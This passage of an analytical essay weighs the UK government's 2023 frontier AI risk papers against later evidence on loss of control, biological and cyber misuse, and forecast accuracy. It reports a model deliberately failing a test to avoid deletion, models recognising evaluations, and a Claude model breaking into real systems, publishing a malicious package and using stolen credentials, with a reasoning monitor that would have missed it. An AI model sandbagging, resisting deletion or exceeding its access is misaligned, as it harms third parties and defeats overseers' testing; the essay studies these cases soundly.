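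Two Oxford academics disputed Sunak's reasons. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher, denied that regulation and innovation are opposites, and said car safety rules had led to important inventions. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved that the papers paid attention to near-term risks, but thought Sunak's view of how well people understand AI was "overly bleak" given how much research there was. He added that a law can state what a society values without describing any particular technology. Europe's 1995 Data Protection Directive included rules on automated processing, and laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a machine discriminates.

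People who thought extreme risks were fantasy also objected to relying on voluntary company policies. In *Figuring on Biggering*, a blog post from the week of the summit, Stilgoe dismissed "imaginary risks from magical technologies", then wrote that governments "can't trust companies to scale responsibly by themselves". Miotti, who thought those risks might kill everyone, had already objected to the same policies.

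The Institute for Government was kinder. Gill thought Sunak was right to want the facts before choosing solutions, and right to attend to unlikely but severe risks, as Covid had shown. But Britain had not yet worked out its domestic position on AI, and he wondered whether it was trying to lead the world too soon.

Sunak's reply that rules should follow understanding is a good one for some rules, such as Miotti's cap. DSIT reported that better algorithms had roughly halved, each year, the computing power needed for a given performance. At that rate, a system that took 10^24 operations to train in 2023 would take about an eighth as many in 2026, and would fall well below a fixed cap. Miotti knew this and wanted the international laboratory to keep revising the threshold, but parliaments seldom revise laws every year.

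The reply is much weaker against rules meant to improve understanding of AI. A government can require developers to report serious accidents or let in outside testers without first knowing how their models work. If lack of knowledge was the obstacle, such laws would have been a sensible place to start. Wheeler suggested making external testing part of an approvals process for new models.

In early December 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI safety. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had noted this the previous month in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). But the government had tabled a clause that, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

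By then ministers had a different reason for caution. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary in the Labour government, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Holweg had made a similar point in 2023, calling British rules irrelevant to most AI companies because those companies would follow a global standard. According to Constantin, officials also feared that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

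This exposes a difficulty in Sunak's plan to learn first and legislate later. The institute learns through the voluntary cooperation of AI companies, which a law might threaten, so better understanding does not by itself make legislating easier. Rogoyski had said in 2023 that access to the models would be a clear test of the institute. The committee proposed giving the institute a legal basis, since voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, disagreed with Reynolds and said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

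## Was the evidence for loss of control too speculative?

The evidence was thin in 2023, and the most important part of the argument was theoretical. But DSIT admitted much of this, and the evidence was good enough for its limited aim of showing that loss of control deserved more research. By late 2026 AI systems were far more capable, and some had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. In the cases Anthropic has studied, however, its models were trying to finish a task, and the company found no sign that they were seeking power for its own sake.

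### Disposition and capability

The UK government wrote in the discussion paper that an AI system could actively take control away from people only if it had both the disposition to act in ways that reduce human control and the capability to succeed "in the face of countermeasures".

The disposition could come from a person. DSIT mentioned terrorists and people who think advanced AI would be humanity's natural successor. Either might give a system a harmful objective, such as preserving itself. This requires only one reckless or malicious person with access to a capable enough system, and doesn't depend on a theory about machines' goals.

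It could also arise by accident, which is the more disputed idea. DSIT's reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not know how to ensure that an AI system pursues the goals they intend.
2. Many of the goals it might pursue instead would be easier to reach if people had less control over it.
3. Future systems may consistently do whatever advances their goals.
4. A future system might therefore reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

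Experiments supported only the claim about developers. In one study that DSIT cited, researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin.

DSIT cited a chapter of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the claim that many goals are easier to reach with less human control. The claim is plausible, since a system that people can switch off may not get to finish what it is doing. The idea that systems will consistently advance their goals is harder to accept, and DSIT supported it with two more works of theory. A program that runs past a coin has learned the wrong behaviour, but that is very different from pursuing one aim in many different situations and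 working around anyone who gets in the way. The AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops and did not consistently pursue any goal.

DSIT had more direct evidence about capability, though each finding covered only a small part of what a system would need.

| Capability | What DSIT reported in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and afterwards agreed with its opinion considerably more often |
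| Flattery | Models tended to respond as though they shared the user's views, and larger models did so more |
| Deception | Models could keep up coherent lies in simple games, and larger models lied more persuasively |
| Cyber attack | Models were making attacks easier for people, and future agents might carry them out alone |
| Copying themselves and adapting online | No system could do this, but agents could perform some of the tasks involved |

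The people in the online study changed what they said in a survey. A system could gain control of something important only if people handed over money, passwords or authority, and perhaps kept doing so after becoming suspicious. DSIT acknowledged that some experts thought AI would never develop such abilities.

DSIT had better evidence for the start of the other route to loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI. It cited a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 43 per cent of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. Some of its other examples are weaker. It described medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients or recommended the wrong prescriptions as "misaligned", but they may simply have been bad programs, and they were narrow systems of the kind that the paper otherwise excluded. There was also no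 evidence for the stage that would make this route catastrophic, when people notice the problem but can no longer take the decisions back, and DSIT relied on an analogy with climate change instead.

DSIT wrote that "some experts are concerned" that future advanced systems will seek influence and reduce human control, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". Stuart Armstrong called this fear a "bold claim", but he stated it less cautiously than DSIT did and added the destruction of humanity to it.

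### What a failure to rule out a risk can justify

GO-Science's statement in Annex A that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat described how little anyone knew. Whether failing to rule out a threat is also evidence of danger depends on how good the tests are.

If 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, a test that fails every dangerous system and a tenth of the safe ones will fail 10 dangerous systems and 99 safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous therefore rises from 1 per cent before the test to about 9 per cent (10 out of 109) if it fails. If the test failed almost every system, safe or dangerous, a failure would leave the chance at about 1 per cent.

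The safety tests available in 2023 were much closer to useless than to reliable. DSIT called safety testing "ad-hoc", and GO-Science wrote that there were no universally agreed ways to measure the riskiest characteristics. Nobody could have ruled out an existential threat from future AI even if it was going to be harmless, so the failure to rule one out was not evidence that the threat was real.

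Speculative evidence for loss of control could still be a reason for research, because a small chance of a large loss can be worth investigating. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that future systems will be disposed to reduce human control, a one-in-ten chance that such systems will be capable enough to succeed, and a one-in-ten chance that those capable systems will control something important enough to cause a disaster. The chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would cost Britain £1 trillion, the expected loss is £1 billion. A research programme with a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to halve the danger would then be worth £50 million. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the same programme would be worth £50,000, which might pay one researcher for a year.

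These numbers are invented, but they show why a government needs less evidence to pay for a study than to ban a product.

This argument has the same problem as Wheeler's case for early safeguards, which is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Counting the deaths of eight billion people at £2 million each would raise the loss from £1 trillion to £16,000 trillion. The same research would then be worth £800,000 even if the probability of disaster were one in a billion. Anyone can invent thousands of stories about the end of the world that nobody can rule out at those odds, and no government could afford to investigate them all. Some of these stories would even justify opposite policies, since AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die of a disease that AI would have cured.

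This is a good objection to relying on GO-Science's most famous sentence alone. A government needs some positive reason to study one danger before another. The UK government had several reasons to study loss of control: an unsolved technical problem, small examples of that problem in the laboratory, and companies that were openly trying to build much more capable systems. Most invented catastrophes have no comparable evidence behind them. The case for research rested on this modest evidence and would have been about as strong without GO-Science's sentence.

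### Tarassenko's objection to extrapolation

The Oxford engineer Lionel Tarassenko, replying to Sunak's speech in the University of Oxford collection, doubted that much could be gained by thinking about long-term risks without data. He was one of the experts whom GO-Science thanked in Annex A. GO-Science had already accepted part of his point, calling quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress.

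Some extrapolations are much safer than others. As DSIT explained, language models get better at predicting the next word as developers use more computing power and data. This improvement is regular enough to describe with formulas called scaling laws, which had held over many orders of magnitude, so extending the curve a little further has evidence behind it. There was no such curve for the tendency to resist being switched off. The prediction that a more capable system might seek influence came from an argument about goals, so its strength depends on the strength of that argument.

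GO-Science speculated in 2023 that future models might be able to distinguish a test from real use, and this has since come true. In its scenario about a very powerful system in 2030, the evaluators cannot tell whether the system recognises the test and is therefore concealing something.

Parts of that scenario happened early. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment, reports that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The assessment was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had also commented on DSIT's draft. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) described this "evaluation awareness" as a growing problem for loss-of-control tests. Apollo tests models for deception and was asking for more access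 to their inner workings, so it had some interest in stressing the problem.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by the think tank IAPS, describes an example from 2025. OpenAI and Apollo gave a model called o3 some chemistry questions and hid a note among them warning that a high score would lead to deletion. The model worked out all the right answers and then failed on purpose.

The researchers had planted the note, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would do this without such a strong hint. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that prompts can induce apparently strategic behaviour in models that have no real aims. They may be right, but a model that fails a test when a prompt hints that it should is still a problem for the people running the test. If dangerous systems can recognise tests and behave well in them, a good result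 is weaker evidence of safety.

By 2026, evaluators had to solve a specific problem that GO-Science had predicted, which suggests that thinking ahead without much data had some value. This one correct guess does not refute Tarassenko, because GO-Science made many guesses and some were likely to come true.

### Are dangerous abilities just in-context learning?

The most technical criticism was Harish Tayyar Madabushi's argument that language models have no emergent reasoning, and so no hidden dangers.

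*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can predict emergent abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while one with 13 billion got 8 per cent and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If arithmetic can arise this suddenly, the ability to deceive people or break into computers might too.

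Researchers disagree about how sudden these jumps are. Some found that progress on arithmetic looks much smoother if a model gets partial credit for a nearly correct answer. Berti and colleagues object that this can reward useless answers. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong, but it is out by 7,000. Strict marking is probably also more relevant to danger, since a nearly correct plan for breaking into a computer may achieve nothing until a small improvement makes it work.

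Tayyar Madabushi's criticism relied on *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a study he co-wrote with Lu and others. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt gives 5 as the answer to 1 + 3 and 20 as the answer to 7 + 12, a model may answer 12 when asked for 8 + 3, because each example adds one to the sum.

Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. The exceptions were a quiz about Hindu knowledge, which depends on memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words, which depends on skill with language.

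Commercial chatbots can do many tasks without examples because developers have trained them further to follow instructions. According to Bonial and colleagues, Lu and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments and found that the tasks these instruction-tuned models could do without examples overlapped heavily with those that models could do through in-context learning, which uses examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues concluded that both abilities probably rely on a common mechanism. On this view, instructions serve roughly the same purpose as examples.

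A later study supports them. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their scores correlated significantly with those of the original versions, which were given examples. However, the models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Even if all these results are correct, the reassuring conclusion does not follow. The examples might teach a model a simple pattern, or they might clarify the question so that the model can use a more general skill it already has. The same tasks would become solvable either way, so the overlap between tasks does not show which of these happens.

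Even if in-context learning explains every new ability, developers may still miss some. An ability that depends on the right examples stays hidden until someone supplies them, and a malicious user might think of examples that the developer did not. In-context learning also becomes more powerful as models grow and, according to Lu and colleagues, eventually reaches a critical point at which a model can do a particular task. This may explain where new abilities come from, but not which ones will appear next, and DSIT had said nobody could reliably predict that.

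GO-Science was aware of this weakness. It reported the in-context explanation in Annex A, then added that reliable capabilities, however they arise, could be evidence that existing designs were at least a partial basis for systems that can do many human tasks.

The argument also leaves out two of DSIT's concerns, neither of which requires emergent reasoning. A malicious person can tell a system to do harm, and people can come to depend on a system that reasons badly.

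The study's publicity stretched the inference from the experiments to safety even further. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) announced the published version with a headline about AI in general, although the researchers had tested only language models. Further down, Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, gave a summary much closer to what an experiment with 22 tasks can establish. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the emergence of the complex thinking skills associated with particular threats.

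### How reasoning improved

Tayyar Madabushi's prediction about larger models was more modest than his conclusion about safety. He told the Science Media Centre that "merely continuing to increase model size" was unlikely to produce emergent reasoning. This was a cautious extrapolation, and later progress does not clearly refute it, because developers did more than make their models bigger. They also connected models to other software and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train them to work through problems before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 per cent on a test of PhD-level science questions, better than human experts. Berti and colleagues think the newer models cast doubt on how relevant Lu and colleagues' findings still are.

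DSIT expected abilities to improve not only through larger models but also through better prompts, tools, further training and software that turns a model into an agent. On this point, the discussion paper has proved more accurate than the criticism.

AI agents have improved since GO-Science wrote in Annex A that they would need significant advances before they could do more than basic tasks. In 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP.

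Tayyar Madabushi now makes a narrower claim. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bonial, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues still hold that language models cannot apply knowledge to truly new situations, but they limit this to models that only process text, excluding agents and models with tools. They say it would count against their claim if a model kept performing well after researchers changed the context to rule out help from its training data. A high exam score alone would not be enough, because similar questions may have been in the training data.

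The narrower claim excludes agents with tools, which companies now release, so it cannot support the reassurance that Tayyar Madabushi gave in 2023. But better reasoning is not, by itself, a sign that a system is disposed to reduce human control.

### When models entered real systems

Evidence about disposition is scarcer, and some of the best comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems without permission. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

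All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in setting up the exercises.

In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to get an email address, which required a phone number. To pay for a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service and used it to open an account with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It then uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

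Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its situation as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Evaluators had been worried about models that recognise a test and behave well, but Mythos 5 behaved badly while treating the real world as a test. Anthropic had not tried an exercise with such mixed signals before releasing the model.

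This makes parts of DSIT's argument look less speculative. The discussion paper had described agents that could not correct their own mistakes, but each of these runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and Mythos 5 got round several obstacles. It also looked for money to help with an unrelated task, a small example of how an ordinary goal can make extra resources useful. Anthropic found that one countermeasure, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors would have caught the attack.

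The evidence of a disposition to reduce human control is much weaker. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness, as the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, as they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The models had also been instructed to attack something and were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents most resemble the first scenario in Annex A, in which AI agents put their objectives ahead of avoiding collateral damage and hijack other people's data and computing power.

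In 2024, Tayyar Madabushi told the University of Bath that it was wrong to fear that a model would "go away and do something completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". That description fits what Mythos 5 did, which counts against his view. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This partly supports his long-held argument that people can control models by telling them explicitly what to do.

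The faulty set-up was only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better, but were still willing to do so roughly 30 per cent of the time.

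None of this gives a probability for catastrophic loss of control. The models had no power over armies or banks, and damaging a few companies' systems is very different from defeating everyone who might want to stop the models.

Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight, which is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to notice them. It read the models' written reasoning, reran parts of the incidents and examined the models' internal activity, but warned that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

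Anthropic was also judging its own products. It has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate for at least eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Tarassenko had wanted his proposed study of driverless taxis to be similarly independent, and he thought regulation might be needed if the companies refused to share their data.

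## Was the evidence on biological weapons and cyber attacks sound?

The evidence on biological weapons was weak in 2023, mainly because studies had not compared AI with an ordinary web search, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) admitted. Later trials found that AI helped beginners greatly with biology problems on a computer but much less in a laboratory. The evidence on cyber attacks was also patchy, though its main conclusion has held up better. Most of the checkable forecasts in Annex B came true.

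### What the papers claimed

The discussion paper's firmest statement about misuse is that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep making attacks easier for people with little skill, which means a chance of at least 95 per cent on the probability yardstick. The UK government cited only Annex B for this, where it had made the same prediction without citing a source.

DSIT was much more careful about biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that models had "some ability" to design and troubleshoot experiments, and that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. It also wrote that it "remains unclear" whether frontier AI adds anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". The uplift, meaning how much AI adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what those tools allow, was therefore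 unknown.

This admission is easy to miss because it comes at the end of a paragraph about what future systems might do, although it applies equally to the systems of 2023. A little earlier, DSIT had written that "studies have shown" that AI may provide instruction on how to acquire biological and chemical materials. The note to that sentence cites one study, which was about pandemic viruses.

Readers could not check some of the other sources. Six of the 16 notes in the biological section cite a "forthcoming" report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. DSIT relied on it for some of its worrying claims and some of its reassuring ones, including the statement that significant barriers remained.

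### Studies without a control group

About a week after the British papers came out, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) attacked much of this research in *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post examined the evidence that language models would help people make biological weapons. It focused on a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI about whether developers should let anyone download their most capable models. That paper shared several sources with the British one.

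1a3orn wanted evidence that AI would provide information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information was a large part of what stopped them from carrying out attacks. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so a chatbot that explained atomic physics would make little difference.

The biological section of the discussion paper cites four of the works that 1a3orn examined, but it uses three of them only for limited points. DSIT took a definition from an overview by Sandbrink. It cited two papers on AI systems that plan chemistry experiments, one by Boiko and colleagues and one on a system called ChemCrow, to show that tools make models more capable and that models can direct laboratory robots. 1a3orn objected that human experts had built a great deal of their own knowledge into both systems, including 17 tools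 in ChemCrow, so anyone able to set one up probably did not need the model. That is a good reason not to treat the papers as evidence about terrorists, but DSIT did not use them that way.

The more important source was an experiment by Soice and colleagues, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested several pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The experiment had no comparison group using a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots made the task easier. 1a3orn believed that most of the alarming information was easy to find online, but based this on "a handful of Google searches" rather than a controlled experiment.

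Most of this criticism does not apply to DSIT. It cited the experiment to show that chatbots may give such instructions, and the chatbots in the experiment did give them. It also told readers that studies had not controlled for web search. The paper that 1a3orn attacked cited the same experiment as evidence that AI could reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research.

Several readers thought 1a3orn had gone too far. One reply to *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that information can be public and still hard to use. Someone who wants a custom web application could spend hours learning to build one from free websites, but asking ChatGPT is much easier. This is a good objection to 1a3orn's first test, since saving a person weeks of confused reading is a kind of uplift. But it makes a control group more important, because only a comparison can show how much time AI saves.

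A reader at SecureBio, the biosecurity group where two of the experiment's authors worked, agreed that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk, but replied that researchers in the field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, and should explain what would prove it wrong.

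### Which models were the dangerous ones?

Nicole Wheeler, a Birmingham microbiology researcher, considered specialised biology models more dangerous than frontier AI, but she told the Science Media Centre that this was likely to change as models began to combine scientific literature, images and biological data.

Wheeler and DSIT disagreed more about emphasis than about facts. DSIT had devoted a paragraph to these specialised tools, reporting that they could already design simple new proteins and that frontier AI could make them easier to use. It added that developers often published the tools openly, which made safeguards difficult.

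Her prediction seems to be slowly coming true. A 2026 Transformer article, *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, describes the line between language models and biological design tools as "starting to blur". Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that over the next few years people would start putting their biological questions to AI agents, which would use specialised tools and explain the results in plain language.

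### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial makes the comparison that Soice and colleagues left out, between people with AI and people without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both can use the internet, but only one can also use AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. If the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is the uplift. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined.

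An early example is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which RAND, an American research organisation, published in January 2024. Researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team of three had only the internet, while two others also had a language model. Three extra teams with different kinds of experience brought the total to 15. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for an attack.

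Eight experts in biology or security scored each plan's biology and practical operations separately, from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). Mouton and colleagues then combined the two scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would therefore get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5.

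The study found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with AI and those written without it. The models sometimes produced troubling answers, but these mostly matched information already on the internet. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result supports DSIT's judgement that the systems of the day had a limited effect on biological security.

The RAND trial is modest support, because it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only four teams worked without AI, and Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND had tested only planning, so it may have overstated its results when it concluded that language models did not increase the risk of an attack.

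### What the newer trials found

The next step was to see whether AI could help people do the laboratory work itself. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, December 2023), had given two reasons to doubt that AI would help unskilled people much. They might not know what to ask or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and working with pathogens takes specialised, hands-on skill.

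Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The participants got safety training but no scientific instructions. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

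Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, the effect of AI is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

The intermediate results were more favourable to AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. At that rate, if 20 per cent of beginners would manage a task without AI, about 28 per cent would manage it with AI. But they chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the range of plausible values for the estimate still includes no benefit.

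Participants' opinions changed in line with these figures. Those without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those with it became less impressed by it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and programming problems. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them.

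Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the beginners ample time.

The two trials are more consistent than their headline results suggest, because someone who answers questions about an experiment much better with AI may still make mistakes when carrying it out. Together, the trials support Janjeva and colleagues' doubts about practical skill, but not the idea that beginners would be unable to get useful answers.

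AI companies have also run their own trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons when it tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. In 2023 the company had said the effect of its models was small but warned that the risk could become real within two or three years. By Anthropic's own reckoning, that warning was about right. 1a3orn had complained that outsiders could not see the data behind the warning, and Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier uplift studies had used as few as eight to ten people.

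RAND has also published a far gloomier view. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the supposed difficulty of hands-on skills. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can acquire such skills, but not how often this happens, and making explosives is different from growing viruses. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence about ordinary beginners, although a terrorist might be more determined than a volunteer, and the models tested in the trial are now well behind the best.

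### Cyber attacks

DSIT judged that frontier AI was "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks", mainly by making familiar attacks faster, more effective and larger in scale. It thought the uplift from 2023 models was limited because they often gave false or unhelpful answers, and it did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end.

Some of DSIT's sources were poor. To show that AI creates new attack techniques, DSIT described malicious software that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim. The source was a 2018 conference presentation, four years before ChatGPT, so it was not evidence about the models in the paper. Another note dates an article about ChatGPT to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. DSIT described no trial comparing hackers with and without AI, and this time it did not point out that such evidence was missing.

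The conclusion was more plausible than these sources. Janjeva and colleagues found a clear consensus among their interviewees that AI was making fraudsters more capable. A convincing scam email takes no laboratory work and little more than good language, which is what language models are best at. A criminal can also try again if a model writes a bad scam email or faulty malware, while a similar mistake by a defender might let an attacker in.

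By July 2026, existing models were able to "mount sophisticated cyber attacks", according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). Some had already broken into real organisations' systems during tests. This is good evidence that the models had become capable, but it does not measure how much they help a criminal who already has other hacking tools.

### Harm without malice

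DSIT's misuse section is about deliberate harm. Janjeva and colleagues, who had interviewed more than 50 experts, thought that discussions of national security had long paid too little attention to unintentional harm. They warned of "improper AI adoption", in which organisations use AI where it is unsuitable. A critical infrastructure company might install an unreliable system for fear of falling behind, or employees might paste confidential information into a chatbot. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*, most of the experts also thought such harms were getting too little attention compared with deliberate threats.

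This criticism was of a general habit and applies only partly to the government's papers. In Annex B, the UK government had written that people could pose a threat through "malicious use, misuse or mishap". It listed insecure use among the six most significant types of risk and warned that inappropriate use by a large organisation could lead to cascading failures. But it gave this risk no probability and did not explain how such failures might spread. DSIT covered people's excessive trust in AI elsewhere in the discussion paper, under loss of control.

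### How Annex B's forecasts turned out

Several of Annex B's forecasts have both a probability and a deadline, though the deadlines are a little vague. The government wrote "by 2025", "to 2025" and "over the next 18 months", the last of which would end in about April 2025. The table uses the end of 2025 as the deadline, to allow more time for contrary evidence to appear.

| Possible event | Probability in Annex B | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
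|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development slows | 25–35% | It did not |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | 25–35% | Probably not, depending on the meaning of "fully" |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | They did not |
| Physical supply chains remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks using AI | 95–100% | Very probably |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | None given | Broadly yes |

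The forecast about hacking is the hardest to score. An AI agent came near the top of a cybersecurity competition in 2025, but the organisers of a competition supply the targets and the rules. A real criminal also has to choose victims, make money and avoid the police. The break-ins by AI models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came after the forecast's deadline, but the same forecast would be much harder to defend if the government had made it for the end of 2026.

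Open models, which anyone can download, improved but did not take the lead. When Hong and colleagues chose models for their trial in mid-2025, partly for their scores on biology tests, all the models came from three commercial developers. The trial provides little evidence about supply chains, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials. Even with these supplied, most beginners failed.

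One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. At the midpoint of each range, the first four forecasts score 0.09, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0006, an average of about 0.05. If AI did fully automate hacking in 2025, the average rises to 0.15, which is still better than always answering 50 per cent.

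Four forecasts are too few to prove much, and the one about supply chains was easy. The government erred towards alarm by slightly overestimating the chance of two dangers that did not arrive in time, automated hacking and open models taking the lead. It also overestimated the chance of a slowdown, which was an error towards complacency. These errors are small, since an event with a 30 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

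Annex B's central judgement, that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, has held up well. Janjeva and colleagues reached a similar view. In 2026, Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* named deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks as growing concerns, and people were faking images, making such weapons and breaking into computers long before generative AI. But the judgement is hard to disprove, because almost any new harm resembles an old one. Annex B treats impersonation and scams as existing crimes that AI would accelerate, while DSIT's discussion paper gives the distress caused by a fake kidnapping scam as an example of a "novel" harm.

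Other forecasts are impossible to score. The government wrote that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which nobody could disprove. It also wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware, but did not say less likely than what.

### Evidence that readers could not see

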